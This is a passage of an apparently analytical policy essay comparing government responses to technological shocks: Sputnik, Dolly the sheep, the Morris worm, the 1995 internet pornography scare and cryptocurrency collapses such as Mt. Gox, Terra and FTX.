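Eisenhower told his advisers that he did not want to spend money because of public pressure, but he did so anyway. *Sputnik and the Race for Space* puts the rise in the defense budget at about $2 billion and treats this as something of a victory for him, because the pressure was for much more. In April 1957, six months before Sputnik, he had appointed a panel, known as the Gaither Committee, to study a $40 billion plan for bomb shelters. The committee went far beyond its brief. Its report, delivered a month after the launch, recommended spending an extra $3 billion to $5 billion a year for five years and building an initial force of 600 ICBMs instead of the planned 80. The *Washington Post* published a summary in December.

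NASA's spending grew much more, though Sputnik explains only part of the growth. The *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President* gives the agency's budget as $331 million in fiscal 1959, $964 million in 1961 and $5,250 million in 1965, without adjusting for inflation. Most of the increase came after the Soviet Union put the first person into orbit in April 1961 and President Kennedy decided the following month to aim for the moon. The growth from 1959 to 1961 is a better guide to what a single shock does to a budget than the growth through 1965.

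Much of the demand for more weapons rested on the "missile gap", the belief that the Soviet Union was building ICBMs far faster than the United States. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history, trace it to an intelligence estimate of December 1957. That estimate gave the Soviet missile program an extremely high priority and suggested that it might be a crash program. By August 1959 a panel of outside experts doubted this. The panel had expected 20 to 30 more test flights since its previous meeting, and the Soviet Union had made only 15. But the next estimates, which the agencies approved in February 1960, still projected a large force:

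| Date | Soviet ICBM launchers, actual number | Joint estimate | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint estimate for mid-1961 was thus 35 to 50 times too high. The analysts had seen the Soviet Union repeatedly test its first ICBM and reasonably concluded that it would deploy many of them. They did not know that Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few of these cumbersome missiles and wait for a better model. Satellite photographs and other new intelligence corrected most of the error in 1961. That September, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, though the Air Force still dissented with about 50.

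Eisenhower had good evidence that the Soviet Union had not yet deployed any launchers, from secret U-2 spy plane photographs that he could not mention in public. His confidence that it would not soon do so was partly a judgment, which turned out to be right. The CIA's analysts had the same photographs and had not identified a single launch site by early 1960, but they still expected well over a hundred launchers. Historians often credit Eisenhower with knowing the truth all along, which seems a little too generous.

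A draft talking paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) says that the intelligence estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. The first cause it gives is the effect of the Soviet successes of 1957 on legislators, the public and the estimators themselves. So the official assessments that followed were not independent evidence about the danger, because the people who wrote them had been through the same shock.

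The increase in missile spending was the part of the response closest to overreach, because it was meant to counter a Soviet lead that was mostly imaginary. NASA, ARPA and the education act are harder to criticize for that reason. Their supporters used the missile gap to argue for them, but the agencies and grants had purposes that did not depend on it.

### Dolly: ten days to a ban

The government took its first steps faster after Dolly than after Sputnik, partly because President Clinton already had a body to consult. He had created the National Bioethics Advisory Commission in October 1995, so he needed only to write it a letter. According to *Cloning: Where Do We Go From Here?* (Stith-Coleman, 1998), another report from Congress's research service, he did so within hours of the news reaching him on 24 February 1997.

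Second, the funding ban that followed on 4 March cut no existing funding and stopped no research. Since 1994 Clinton had barred the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, from paying scientists to create embryos for research, and Congress had added its own restrictions. Clinton explained in the March memorandum that these rules did not clearly cover embryos created to be implanted and did not bind every federal agency. Asked how much federal money was going to human cloning, Clinton (1997), in *Remarks Announcing the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings*, replied that as far as he knew there was none. He could not order private laboratories to stop, so he asked them for a voluntary moratorium, and said that the biotechnology firms his staff had contacted seemed glad to join.

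Congress also started work quickly. A senator introduced a bill against federal funding for human cloning on 27 February, three days after Clinton's letter. The same week, the director of the NIH told a House subcommittee that he agreed with the public that cloning people was "repugnant".

The commission reported on 9 June, about two weeks after Clinton's 90-day deadline. It called any attempt to create a child by cloning morally unacceptable "at this time", chiefly because the method was not safe. The Scottish team had needed 277 fused eggs to get one lamb. The commission recommended a federal law, and Clinton sent Congress a draft the same day with his *Message to the Congress Transmitting Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition Legislation* (1997).

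The draft banned using the Dolly technique to create a human being but expressly protected the cloning of genes, cells, tissues and animals. It required the commission to review the subject again in the fifth year after passage, when the science might have changed. No member of Congress introduced it that year.

### How a dispute about embryos blocked the ban

Interest revived when Richard Seed, a physicist from the Chicago area, announced on national radio on 7 January 1998 that he planned to open a clinic to clone people. Seed had little prospect of success, but within three days Clinton was urging Congress to act. Wright records that thirteen days after the broadcast, the acting head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said existing law already gave the agency authority over human cloning, as a form of cellular or genetic therapy. Anyone who wanted to try it would need the agency's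 approval.

Six more cloning bills followed within a few weeks. The two main ones, from early February, both aimed to prevent cloned babies, but they drew the line in different places. The difference comes from how the technique works:

1. A scientist removes the nucleus from an egg and fuses the egg with an adult cell.
2. The egg begins to divide and becomes an embryo.
3. Someone may then transfer the embryo to a woman's uterus, where it might grow into a baby. Or a researcher may keep it in the laboratory for a few days and use its cells to study or treat disease.

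The bill from the Republicans Trent Lott and Christopher Bond would have banned creating cloned human embryos. The bill from the Democrat Dianne Feinstein would have banned only implanting them. On 11 February 1998 the Senate voted 54 to 42 against taking up the Lott-Bond bill. Republicans held 55 seats, so at least nine of them voted against their leader, Lott.

Many legislators preferred no ban to the wrong ban. Someone who believes that an embryo has the moral standing of a person would see Feinstein's narrow ban as allowing scientists to create human beings and then requiring their destruction, because implanting them would be a crime. Someone who hopes for new treatments would see Lott's broad ban as outlawing valuable medical research to prevent something that no serious laboratory was attempting. Each side ranked its own bill first, no ban second and the other side's bill last. Since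 41 senators can usually block a bill by refusing to end debate, either side could keep things as they were.

Not every legislator felt this strongly, and a compromise needed the support of only some of them. But the stakes rose in November 1998, when scientists first grew human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any kind of tissue. Cloned embryos might supply such cells matched to a particular patient. In November 2001 a Massachusetts company announced that it had cloned human embryos for that purpose, though they stopped growing after a few divisions.

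The House passed the broad ban on 31 July 2001 by 265 votes to 162. (Wright's chronology misprints the first figure as 256.) The Senate received the bill the next day and did nothing with it. Twelve other cloning measures introduced that year got no floor vote. In February 2003 the House voted 231 to 174 against an amendment that would have allowed cloning for research, then passed the broad ban again by 241 to 155. That version did not become law either.

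More than a quarter of a century after Dolly, the United States has no federal statute that bans human cloning. Congress still bars the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the NIH, from funding research that creates or destroys embryos, and it renews this rule in the department's annual budget. The FDA claims authority over human cloning based on its reading of older drug and biologics laws. Some states have their own bans, beginning with California in 1997, and these differ on whether research cloning is legal. A privately funded scientist therefore faces rules that vary by state and would also have to apply to the FDA, which would almost certainly refuse.

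### The same problem abroad

European governments agreed on a ban by avoiding the question that divided Congress. The Council of Europe, an organization of European states separate from the European Union, opened a protocol against human cloning for signature on 12 January 1998, 324 days after the Dolly announcement. The protocol prohibits any intervention that seeks to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. It lets each country decide what counts as a "human being", so states can sign whether or not they permit embryo research.

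The Council could also attach the protocol to a general convention on human rights and medicine that it had finished shortly before. The protocol took effect in March 2001 and binds only the states that ratify it. Britain and Germany did not sign. Britain considered the convention too restrictive about embryos, while many Germans considered it too lax.

Britain seemed not to need a new law, because its Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 already required a license for any work on human embryos, and the government took this to cover cloned ones. However, the act described an embryo as one in which fertilization is complete, and the Dolly technique involves no fertilization. The ProLife Alliance, which opposed embryo research, took the government to court on this point. On 15 November 2001 a High Court judge agreed with the group, which meant that no British law governed cloned human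 embryos.

The Human Reproductive Cloning Act became law on 4 December, 19 days after the ruling. The act made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilization, but it did not mention research. In January 2002 the Court of Appeal overturned the judge's decision. In 2003 the House of Lords, then the highest court, confirmed that the 1990 act had covered cloned embryos all along, so the gap that the emergency law was meant to close had never existed in law. Parliament replaced the emergency law with broader legislation in 2008.

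Britain's statute came almost five years after Dolly was announced but less than three weeks after the court ruling, so how fast Britain acted depends on which event one treats as the shock. The ruling is the better starting point for predicting how quickly Parliament can legislate, while Dolly is better for predicting how quickly a scientific demonstration leads to a statute.

The United Nations reached the same deadlock as the United States. France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001, expecting almost every country to support it. The United States, Costa Rica and many others wanted the treaty to ban cloning for research as well, but Britain and other countries that allowed such research refused. In November 2003 a committee of the General Assembly voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter. On 8 March 2005 the Assembly voted 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, to adopt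 a declaration calling on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning that are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. The declaration is not binding, and Britain said it would continue to permit cloning for research.

### Why one shock brought money and the other a ban

The table sets the two US responses side by side:

| | Sputnik | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| First official act | 34 days (4 if a private request counts) | 2 days |
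| First binding measure | 35 days (order to the Army) | 10 days (funding ban) |
| Main federal statute | 298 days | none |
| New federal money | billions of dollars | almost none |

The responses differed partly because people feared different things. After Sputnik, they feared that a rival was ahead. No American law could forbid a Soviet satellite, and slowing down American rocketry would have widened the lead, so the obvious remedy was to do more. A surprisingly strong AI model from a foreign laboratory can raise the same fear. After Dolly, people feared that someone would cross a moral boundary by cloning a human. Competing to clone humans would not have addressed that fear, and American law could reach the people in the country most likely to try.

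Existing federal programs are a second reason. In 1957 the government had four ballistic missile programs, a satellite project and NACA's laboratories. The contractors, officers and scientists who worked on them could use more money immediately and had reasons to ask for it. In 1997 no federal program was cloning people, so nobody lost a grant or a job when Clinton banned such programs. This made the ban easy to issue and meant that no organized group was asking the government to pay for the technology.

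Two cases can't show which reason matters more, because Sputnik involved both a rival and an existing program, and Dolly involved neither. To tell them apart, we would need a shock in which a rival takes the lead in a technology the government has never funded, or one in which a large existing program crosses a moral boundary. Divided government does not explain the difference, since Eisenhower, a Republican, and Clinton, a Democrat, both faced a Congress controlled by the other party.

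Neither reason explains why Congress finished its work after Sputnik and failed after Dolly. A better explanation may be that money is easy to divide. Eisenhower thought the extra defense spending was unnecessary, the Gaither Committee wanted at least $3 billion a year, and the increase ended up at about $2 billion. Scholarships became loans, and Johnson got his space council in return for a quicker bill. Each side preferred these compromises to nothing. After Dolly, the dispute over whether to allow cloned embryos in laboratories had no obvious midpoint.

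Britain also reached a compromise, but much earlier. In 1990, after years of argument, Parliament allowed research on embryos up to 14 days old under a licensing authority, and in January 2001 it extended the permitted purposes to include work on stem cells. When the High Court ruled, most members of Parliament could therefore vote on cloned babies without reopening the question of embryo research. In the United States the dispute over embryo research was still unresolved, as was clear well before Dolly from the funding restrictions of 1994 and 1996. Someone forecasting the cloning ban in February 1997 would have learned more from those restrictions than from how many Americans disliked the idea of cloning people.

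## Early internet scares: a worm and a panic over pornography

Sputnik and Dolly involved different technologies, which alone might explain why the US government responded to them so differently. Two early internet scares allow a comparison within a single technology. Defense officials responded to the 1988 worm by setting up a small team of specialists, while Congress responded to the 1995 pornography scare by passing a criminal law.

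The internet changed between the two shocks. In 1988 it connected about 60,000 computers, used mostly by researchers. By 1996 it connected more than nine million, and as many as 40 million people could use it.

### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released what became known as the Morris worm on 2 November 1988 to show how weak network security was. *United States v. Morris* (1991), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, explains how the worm caused harm. It checked whether a computer already had a copy and normally left the computer alone if so. Morris worried that programmers would protect their machines by making them falsely report a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway one in every seven times it got that answer. He underestimated how often it would return to the same machine, and the copies piled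 up until many computers stopped working.

The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that this number had a weak basis. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that the worm had reached 10% of its own machines, and someone apparently applied that share to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who questioned users estimated that the worm had infected 1,000 to 3,000 computers and caused losses of $100,000 to $10 million. The worm destroyed no files, though experts told the auditors that a slightly different version could have.

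University programmers did most of the work of stopping the worm. Within about a day, a group at Berkeley posted fixes for both software flaws it exploited, and most sites were clear by the evening of 4 November. Federal officials could act quickly only on networks they ran themselves. According to the chronology in the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988), the agency running the military's unclassified network cut its mail links to the research network late on the morning of 3 November. It restored them the next day.

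### A response team in twelve days

William Scherlis and Stephen Squires of DARPA, the defense research agency created after Sputnik, spent three days answering calls and passing repairs from one site to another. The worm had slowed the network so badly that a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, a few miles away.

On 8 November they sent the agency's director a memo proposing a "National Computer Infection Action Team". It would have a small permanent staff and a list of expert programmers in government, industry and universities to call on in an emergency. The same day, the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, held a review attended by more than 75 researchers and administrators, who also recommended a coordination center and a response team.

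Sources disagree about when the resulting Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) began because some date it from the decision and others from the announcement. *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (Conte, 2015) reports that on 14 November DARPA's deputy director for research, Craig Fields, ran into Larry Druffel, head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and the two agreed to start the team there. The Defense Department announced it on 6 December, the date on a copy of the press release kept by the hackers' magazine Phrack. Another copy of the announcement by DARPA is dated 13 December, probably because someone circulated it again. The team took its first emergency call on the evening of 6 December.

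The best date for the new team's founding is therefore 14 November, and the best date for its announcement is 6 December. Users first noticed the worm on 2 November. The first official act came six days later, if the review meeting counts as an inquiry. The team was founded after 12 days and publicly announced after 34.

Fields and Druffel could settle the matter between themselves, without a statute or special appropriation, because the institute already worked for the Defense Department under DARPA's sponsorship. GAO found in 1989 that CERT consisted of a five-person center and more than 100 specialists on call, and that it had no authority over anyone and could only make recommendations.

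Other defense officials wanted something larger. An assessment team that included Fields also met on 14 November and called for a national center, staffed day and night and modeled on CERT's work. The Department of Homeland Security created a 24-hour unit based partly on CERT in 2003, according to *Computer Security*, an article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. By about 2015 CERT's Pittsburgh team had 250 staff and a budget of $70 million, and more than 300 similar teams existed around the world. Scherlis told the magazine that the spread of separate teams was a success because nobody would have trusted a single team with sensitive information.

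### What the auditors and the courts did

GAO's 1989 report answered a request from the chairman of a House subcommittee dated 14 October 1988, nearly three weeks before the worm. His office then agreed with the auditors on what they would cover. The date counts against the claim in *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026), a GW Regulatory Studies Center commentary on AI governance, that no agency was watching for such an event because nobody thought it plausible. The government lacked a plan, but it had some warning, since Congress had already asked about computer security and DARPA officials had dealt with a hoax about a virus in May 1988.

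GAO's auditors found that nobody was in charge of security across the internet, many sites managed passwords and software badly, and companies were slow to supply fixes. More than a month after the worm, several companies had still not fixed the flaws it used. GAO recommended that the president's science adviser set up a group of federal agencies to oversee internet security. The adviser's office did not intend to do so, and GAO later closed the recommendation as not implemented. The proposal needed several agencies to accept a common overseer, whereas creating CERT had needed the agreement of two officials.

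Prosecutors also relied on existing law. No federal statute mentioned viruses, but the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punished anyone who intentionally broke into certain computers and caused losses of at least $1,000. GAO doubted that the act would be easy to apply, because nobody had tried it on a virus, it did not define "access", and it left unclear whether slowing a computer counted as preventing its use.

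A jury nevertheless convicted Morris. The judge sentenced him in May 1990 to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Morris appealed, arguing that he had never meant to cause damage. In 1991 the appeals court held that the government had to prove only that he intended to enter the computers without permission.

Two bills aimed at viruses were before the House by the time of GAO's report, but Congress did not amend the 1986 act until almost six years after the worm. Legislators had little reason to hurry because the act had worked well enough to convict Morris. The U.S. Congress' *Computer Crime Provision of the Crime Bill* (1994) made it an offense to knowingly transmit a program with the intention of causing damage.

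### A bill that came before the study

The pornography scare had no clear starting event. In fall 1994, Carnegie Mellon, the university that housed CERT, removed sexually explicit discussion groups from its campus network and set off an argument over censorship. Senator James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, had already proposed a Communications Decency Act that year. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Internet Censorship Saga* (2005), a set of course readings, records that he reintroduced it on 30 January 1995 and that a committee approved it in March. The bill extended rules written for telephone sex lines to computer networks and made it a crime to expose minors to "indecent" material.

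The committee's chairman planned to block the bill when it reached the full Senate. Exon then asked a friend to download some of the most extreme pictures available, put printouts in a blue folder, and invited senators to look at it during the debate. Television carried the debate live, and few senators wanted to cast a vote that an opponent could call a vote for pornography. In mid-June the Senate voted 84 to 16 to add his measure to a large telecommunications bill.

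*Time* magazine's "cyberporn" cover story, written by Philip Elmer-DeWitt, appeared on 26 June, after that vote. The Congressional Record's *Cyberporn* (1995) reprints the article, which reported a forthcoming study by Marty Rimm of Carnegie Mellon. Elmer-DeWitt later wrote that Exon had looked through a folder of Rimm's findings, but his 1995 article says the folder held the pictures from Exon's friend.

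The study cannot have caused the Senate's vote, although the course readings call the scare a large factor in the act's passage. The bill already existed, and it won that vote, its most lopsided, before most people had heard of the study. The study may have kept the bill alive afterward, when the House of Representatives still had to act and its speaker, Newt Gingrich, had called Exon's measure a violation of free speech.

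### What the 83.5% measured

On the day the story appeared, Senator Charles Grassley told the Senate that Carnegie Mellon had surveyed 900,000 images. He said that "83.5 percent of all computerized photographs available on the Internet are pornographic", and then repeated the figure.

Grassley had combined two separate numbers. According to *Time*, the team had surveyed 917,410 pictures, descriptions, stories and film clips, all sexually explicit. The 83.5% was the share of pictures that were pornographic in the Usenet groups where people stored images. Usenet was a system of public message boards on the internet, most of which carried only text.

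The same article reported that pornographic pictures made up about 3% of Usenet messages, and that Usenet made up 11.5% of internet traffic. Multiplying the two suggests that these pictures made up about 0.35% of internet traffic. This estimate is crude, because a picture takes up more traffic than a text message, but Grassley's number is more than 200 times larger. Much of the study also concerned private bulletin boards, which charged for membership and generally asked for proof of age.

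As soon as the study appeared, civil liberties groups, sociologists and other academics objected to its methods, and users of an online forum called the WELL investigated its author, Marty Rimm. *Finding Marty Rimm* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2015) describes the study as an undergraduate paper in a law journal. Students edit most American law journals, so publication did not mean that experts in survey research had checked it. Rimm had also written a handbook advising pornographers on how to make money. He gave interviews for a couple of weeks and then disappeared from public view.

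Elmer-DeWitt calls the story the worst of his 35-year career, and says he sensed that the study was weak as he wrote but feared losing the cover. The lawyer Mike Godwin, who led much of the criticism, believes that religious campaigners arranged the affair. Nobody has proved this, and it isn't needed to explain what happened, since the magazine had an exclusive and a senator had a bill to promote.

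Congress still passed the act on 1 February 1996, more than six months after the study had been discredited.

### From signature to Supreme Court

President Clinton signed the Communications Decency Act as part of the telecommunications law on 8 February 1996, 227 days after the cover story. The act set a penalty of up to two years in prison for knowingly sending indecent material to minors, or for displaying "patently offensive" material where minors could see it. *Obscenity and Indecency in a Digital Age* (Bilstad, 1997) explains that health groups were worried because organizations that ran online discussions of AIDS or breast cancer could not keep minors out, and in some cases wanted to reach them.

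Lawmakers had plenty of warning that the courts might object. The constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe had called Exon's bill "a frontal assault on the First Amendment", which protects free speech. The act provided for a special three-judge court to hear challenges, which suggests Congress expected some.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the day the law was signed. On 15 February a judge temporarily blocked the ban on sending indecent material because the word "indecent" was too vague, according to the later ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, *ACLU v. Reno* (1996). The attorney general agreed not to prosecute under the ban on displaying offensive material until the court had ruled. In that ruling, on 11 June, three judges blocked enforcement of both bans. One judge, Stewart Dalzell, wrote that regulating online content "could burn the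 global village to roast the pig".

The Supreme Court upheld that decision on 26 June 1997, in *Reno v. ACLU*, 504 days after the signing. Justice John Paul Stevens's majority opinion gave several reasons:

- **Vagueness.** The act did not define "indecent" or "patently offensive", so people who feared prison would avoid lawful subjects such as birth control.
- **Adults' rights.** Most people who posted material had no affordable way to check readers' ages, so protecting children would also have kept lawful material from adults.
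- **Milder methods.** Parents could use filtering software, which restricted only what their own children saw.
- **The medium.** Earlier cases allowed tighter control of broadcasting, but the internet had no shortage of channels and users rarely came upon such material by accident.

The government also argued that indecent material was driving people away from the internet. Stevens found this "singularly unpersuasive" because the number of users was growing extremely fast. All nine justices rejected the ban on display. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist, would have upheld the ban on sending such material only when the sender knew that every recipient was a minor.

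### What survived

The ACLU did not contest the parts of the act that covered obscenity and child pornography, which were already crimes. The most important surviving provision was Section 230, which came from Exon's opponents. Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wanted to keep federal regulators away from the internet and help parents block content they disliked. The House adopted their plan 420 to 4 in August 1995, and negotiators put it into the final law alongside Exon's bans.

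Section 230 generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post, and protects sites that remove offensive material in good faith. American social media companies have depended on it ever since. The act is hard to classify as a single response because its criminal provisions count as overreach, but Section 230, which drew little notice at the time, became one of the most important rules governing the internet.

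The campaign against online pornography also continued. Senator Dan Coats, Exon's cosponsor, introduced a narrower bill in November 1997, and Congress passed a version of it in 1998. Courts blocked that law too, and it never took effect. In 2025, however, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Legislators got a version of what Exon wanted only after three decades, with narrower wording and better technology.

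### Was it a moral panic?

The sociologist Stanley Cohen popularized the term "moral panic" in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of the reaction to fights between groups of young people at English seaside resorts. In a moral panic, people come to see a group or condition as a threat to society's values. The press describes it in stereotypes, respected figures condemn it, and officials respond out of proportion to the danger. Cohen later stressed that the term implies only that people exaggerated the extent or importance of something, not that nothing happened.

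Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favors light regulation of technology, applied the idea to new media in a 2013 article on "technopanics". He argued that each new medium brings exaggerated fears, especially for children, but that people usually adapt, so early restrictions risk blocking useful things before people have had time to adapt to the harmful ones. He recommended trying education and better tools for parents before passing new laws.

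The events of 1995 fit this account well. They also resemble the availability cascades described by Kuran and Sunstein, because vivid pictures moved senators more than any estimate of harm. A weakness of the technopanic argument is that it is easiest to make afterward, once everyone knows which fears were exaggerated, whereas a forecaster needs to identify those fears while the alarm is still growing.

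Some fears about children online proved sound. In 1995 the head of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children knew of 10 or 12 prominent cases in the past year in which adults had used the internet to lure children. In 2023 the center received more than 36 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation online, though many concerned copies of the same images, so the figure is not a count of victims. The small number of cases known in 1995 was a poor guide to the harm that followed once almost every child was online.

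This does not justify the act, however. Sharing child pornography was already illegal, and federal agents had arrested about 40 people for trading it online two years earlier. *Time* reported that the Justice Department had not asked for new laws against pornography. Exon's main addition was to ban material that adults could legally see. Both sides of the technopanic dispute could therefore be right about 1995, since people had reason to worry about children but Congress aimed much of its response at something else.

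### Why the responses differed

The people who decided what to do after the worm had handled the emergency themselves. They knew the hardest problem had been finding out who had a working repair, so they designed a team to solve it. They controlled a budget that could cover five people, and nobody lost anything when the team opened. In the 1995 panic over pornography, the decision rested with legislators who had to vote in public on a subject that embarrassed them. They already had a bill, and attaching it to a telecommunications bill that industry badly wanted made it much easier to pass. Some may also have counted on the courts to remove whatever went too far.

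This helps explain why Congress could pass a law on pornography but not on human cloning. In the cloning debate, each side preferred no law to its opponents' version, whereas few senators in 1995 opposed a pornography law strongly enough to say so on television.

The two shocks also differed in ways that had little to do with who responded. The worm was a technical fault, and programmers agreed on what counted as fixing it. In the pornography panic, Americans disagreed about what children should be able to see, and the Constitution limited what Congress could do. Even if Congress had handled the worm and DARPA the pornography, the two outcomes might have differed considerably.

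CERT's long life is also weaker evidence of success than it appears. The team could only give advice, so nobody had a reason to sue it, and there was no law for Congress to repeal. In 1989 GAO thought the team was useful but not enough. In 2015 Scherlis, who had proposed the team, told Conte that attacks on computers had become "a constant barrage".

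## Cryptocurrency collapses: one technology, several governments

The worm and the pornography scare tested one government. Failures of cryptocurrency businesses have affected several governments, which had different laws in place at the time. Comparing their responses helps show how much of a response comes from the shock and how much from the country.

A cryptocurrency is a digital token that people can send to each other without a bank, using a shared public record of transactions. Most people buy tokens through an exchange, a company that matches buyers with sellers and usually keeps its customers' tokens for them. Customers can lose all the tokens they keep there if the exchange is careless or dishonest. A stablecoin is a token that is supposed to hold a steady price, usually one dollar.

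### Four collapses

| Collapse | When the public learned | What failed | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mt. Gox, Tokyo | 26 February 2014 | An exchange could not find its customers' bitcoin | $480 million |
| Coincheck, Tokyo | 26 January 2018 | Thieves broke into an exchange | 58 billion yen ($530 million) |
| Terra and Luna | 9 May 2022 | A stablecoin and its companion token lost their value | at least $40 billion |
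| FTX, the Bahamas | 8 November 2022 | An exchange had spent its customers' deposits | $8 billion |

The Terra figure is not comparable with the others because it measures the fall in the market value of two tokens, and much of that value existed only on paper. The other figures measure what the exchanges owed their customers or lost to thieves.

Terra's software let anyone swap one TerraUSD, its stablecoin, for a dollar's worth of newly created Luna, its companion token. This mechanism, rather than a matching reserve of dollars, was meant to keep TerraUSD at one dollar. If TerraUSD slipped to 98 cents, traders could buy it, swap it for a dollar of Luna, sell the Luna and keep two cents, and their buying pushed the price back up. This worked only while people wanted Luna. In May 2022 many holders tried to get out of TerraUSD at once, and every swap created more Luna and lowered its price.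 As the price fell, each swap created more tokens, from one-eightieth of a token with Luna at $80 to 100 tokens with Luna at one cent. Within a week Luna was almost worthless.

FTX failed in a more old-fashioned way, because its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, let his own trading firm use billions of dollars that customers had deposited with the exchange. When customers rushed to withdraw their money, FTX did not have it. The exchange stopped withdrawals on 8 November and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

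### Japan: no law, then a license, then a tighter one

Japan had the earliest of these collapses, and its government at first chose not to regulate. Kozuka's *Modernization of Payment Systems Law in Japan* describes two written replies to a member of parliament in March 2014, in which the government said that it was collecting information, that no agency was responsible for bitcoin exchanges and that it planned no legislation. In June a group of ruling-party legislators proposed voluntary guidelines instead of a law, and an official study group later saw no need to address the subject.

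One probable reason is that few of the victims were Japanese. They made up 0.8% of the exchange's 127,000 claimants, or about 1,000 people.

Foreign governments changed Japan's decision. In June 2015 the G7 leaders promised "appropriate regulation of virtual currencies" as part of their effort against terrorism. The same month the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, recommended that countries consider applying those standards to exchanges. A Japanese working group proposed a registration system that December. The lawyers Totsuka, Kawai and Hayashi date the resulting law to 25 May 2016, more than two years after Mt. Gox failed but less than one year after the G7 statement.

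Japan's law required exchanges to register with the Financial Services Agency, check their customers' identities, accept outside audits and keep customers' money and tokens separate from their own. It is debatable whether this was a response to Mt. Gox. According to Kozuka, the working group cited international concern about crime, and also the bankruptcy as a reason to protect users. In South Korea, a rough comparison, exchanges had suffered thefts but no failure on the scale of Mt. Gox, and when the country began registering them in 2021, its rules dealt mainly with money laundering. Mt. Gox may therefore have influenced the content of Japan's law more than the decision to pass one.

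When thieves robbed the Coincheck exchange in 2018, Japan's Financial Services Agency had powers it had lacked in 2014. It ordered Coincheck to improve its business on 29 January, three days after the theft (Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by Taro Aso*, 2018). On 30 January it asked the other exchanges to check their systems urgently, and on 2 February it sent inspectors into Coincheck, as Aso, the finance minister, said at another of the agency's press conferences.

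The theft also exposed a gap in the 2016 law, which allowed companies already in business to keep trading while the agency considered their applications. Coincheck was still trading without having completed its registration. About 260,000 customers lost tokens. Coincheck repaid them from its own funds, but the law did not require it to hold enough money to do so.

To address that weakness, the Financial Services Agency's *Summary of Report from Study Group on Virtual Currency Exchange Services* (2018) proposed that any exchange keeping customers' tokens online should own at least as many of the same tokens itself, to repay customers after a theft. It also proposed giving customers a legal claim on the tokens an exchange held for them. This mattered because in 2015 a Tokyo court had refused to return one Mt. Gox customer's bitcoin, reasoning that under Japanese law a person can own only tangible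 things. Parliament amended the law on 31 May 2019, and the changes took effect on 1 May 2020, according to Morrison Foerster's *Japanese Cryptocurrency Update* (2020).

FTX had a Japanese subsidiary, so its failure shows what Japan's rules achieved. On the night of 10 November 2022, before the parent company had filed for bankruptcy, regulators ordered FTX Japan to suspend business. The Financial Services Agency's *Administrative Actions against FTX Japan, Inc* (2022) also lists an order to keep its assets in the country. A few days later, the Financial Services Agency (2022) pointed out that the law already required FTX Japan to hold customers' assets separate from its own. FTX Japan's customers could start withdrawing their assets in February 2023, while customers of the main exchange waited until February 2025 for the first payments from the bankruptcy.

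Japan's rules have not stopped thefts. Another exchange, DMM Bitcoin, lost about $300 million to hackers in 2024, although its parent group repaid its customers.

### South Korea: nineteen bills become one

Do Kwon, who created Terra and Luna, is South Korean, as were many of his customers. Prosecutors in Seoul began investigating within about two weeks of the crash. Legislation took more than a year, even though there were proposals to work from.

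The Financial Services Commission's *Government to Ensure Virtual Asset User Protection, Transaction Transparency and Market Discipline* (2023) describes how the law came about. In August 2022 the government set up a task force with the industry, which favored introducing rules in stages. On 25 April 2023 a legislative subcommittee decided to enact only the most necessary measures. Legislators then merged 19 pending bills into one, which the National Assembly passed on 30 June. The law took effect on 19 July 2024, after a year in which regulators wrote detailed rules and exchanges prepared for them.

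Terra was only one of several scandals in that period. Bloomberg's *South Korea Passes Inaugural Standalone Crypto Bill After Spate of Scandals* (2023) mentions a murder case in Seoul, linked to crypto losses, that increased demands for rules in March 2023, and two crypto lenders that stopped withdrawals in June. The halted withdrawals may have hurried the final vote, but the subcommittee had made its choice two months earlier. As with floods, several similar events may have mattered more than any single one.

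The Korean act does little to address the cause of Terra's collapse. It requires exchanges to keep customers' assets separate and to carry insurance or reserves against hacking, and it punishes price manipulation and insider trading with at least a year in prison or a heavy fine. These rules would help customers of an exchange like FTX, but Terra failed because of the design of the coin itself. Legislators chose the parts of 19 bills that they could agree on quickly and left most of the rules on issuing stablecoins, the ones most relevant to Terra, for later.

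### Europe: a law that was already on its way

The European Commission proposed its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) on 24 September 2020. One reason was Facebook's plan, announced in June 2019, for a stablecoin called Libra. Officials feared that billions of people might adopt a private currency. If any shock explains MiCA, it is probably the Libra announcement, though nobody lost money from it.

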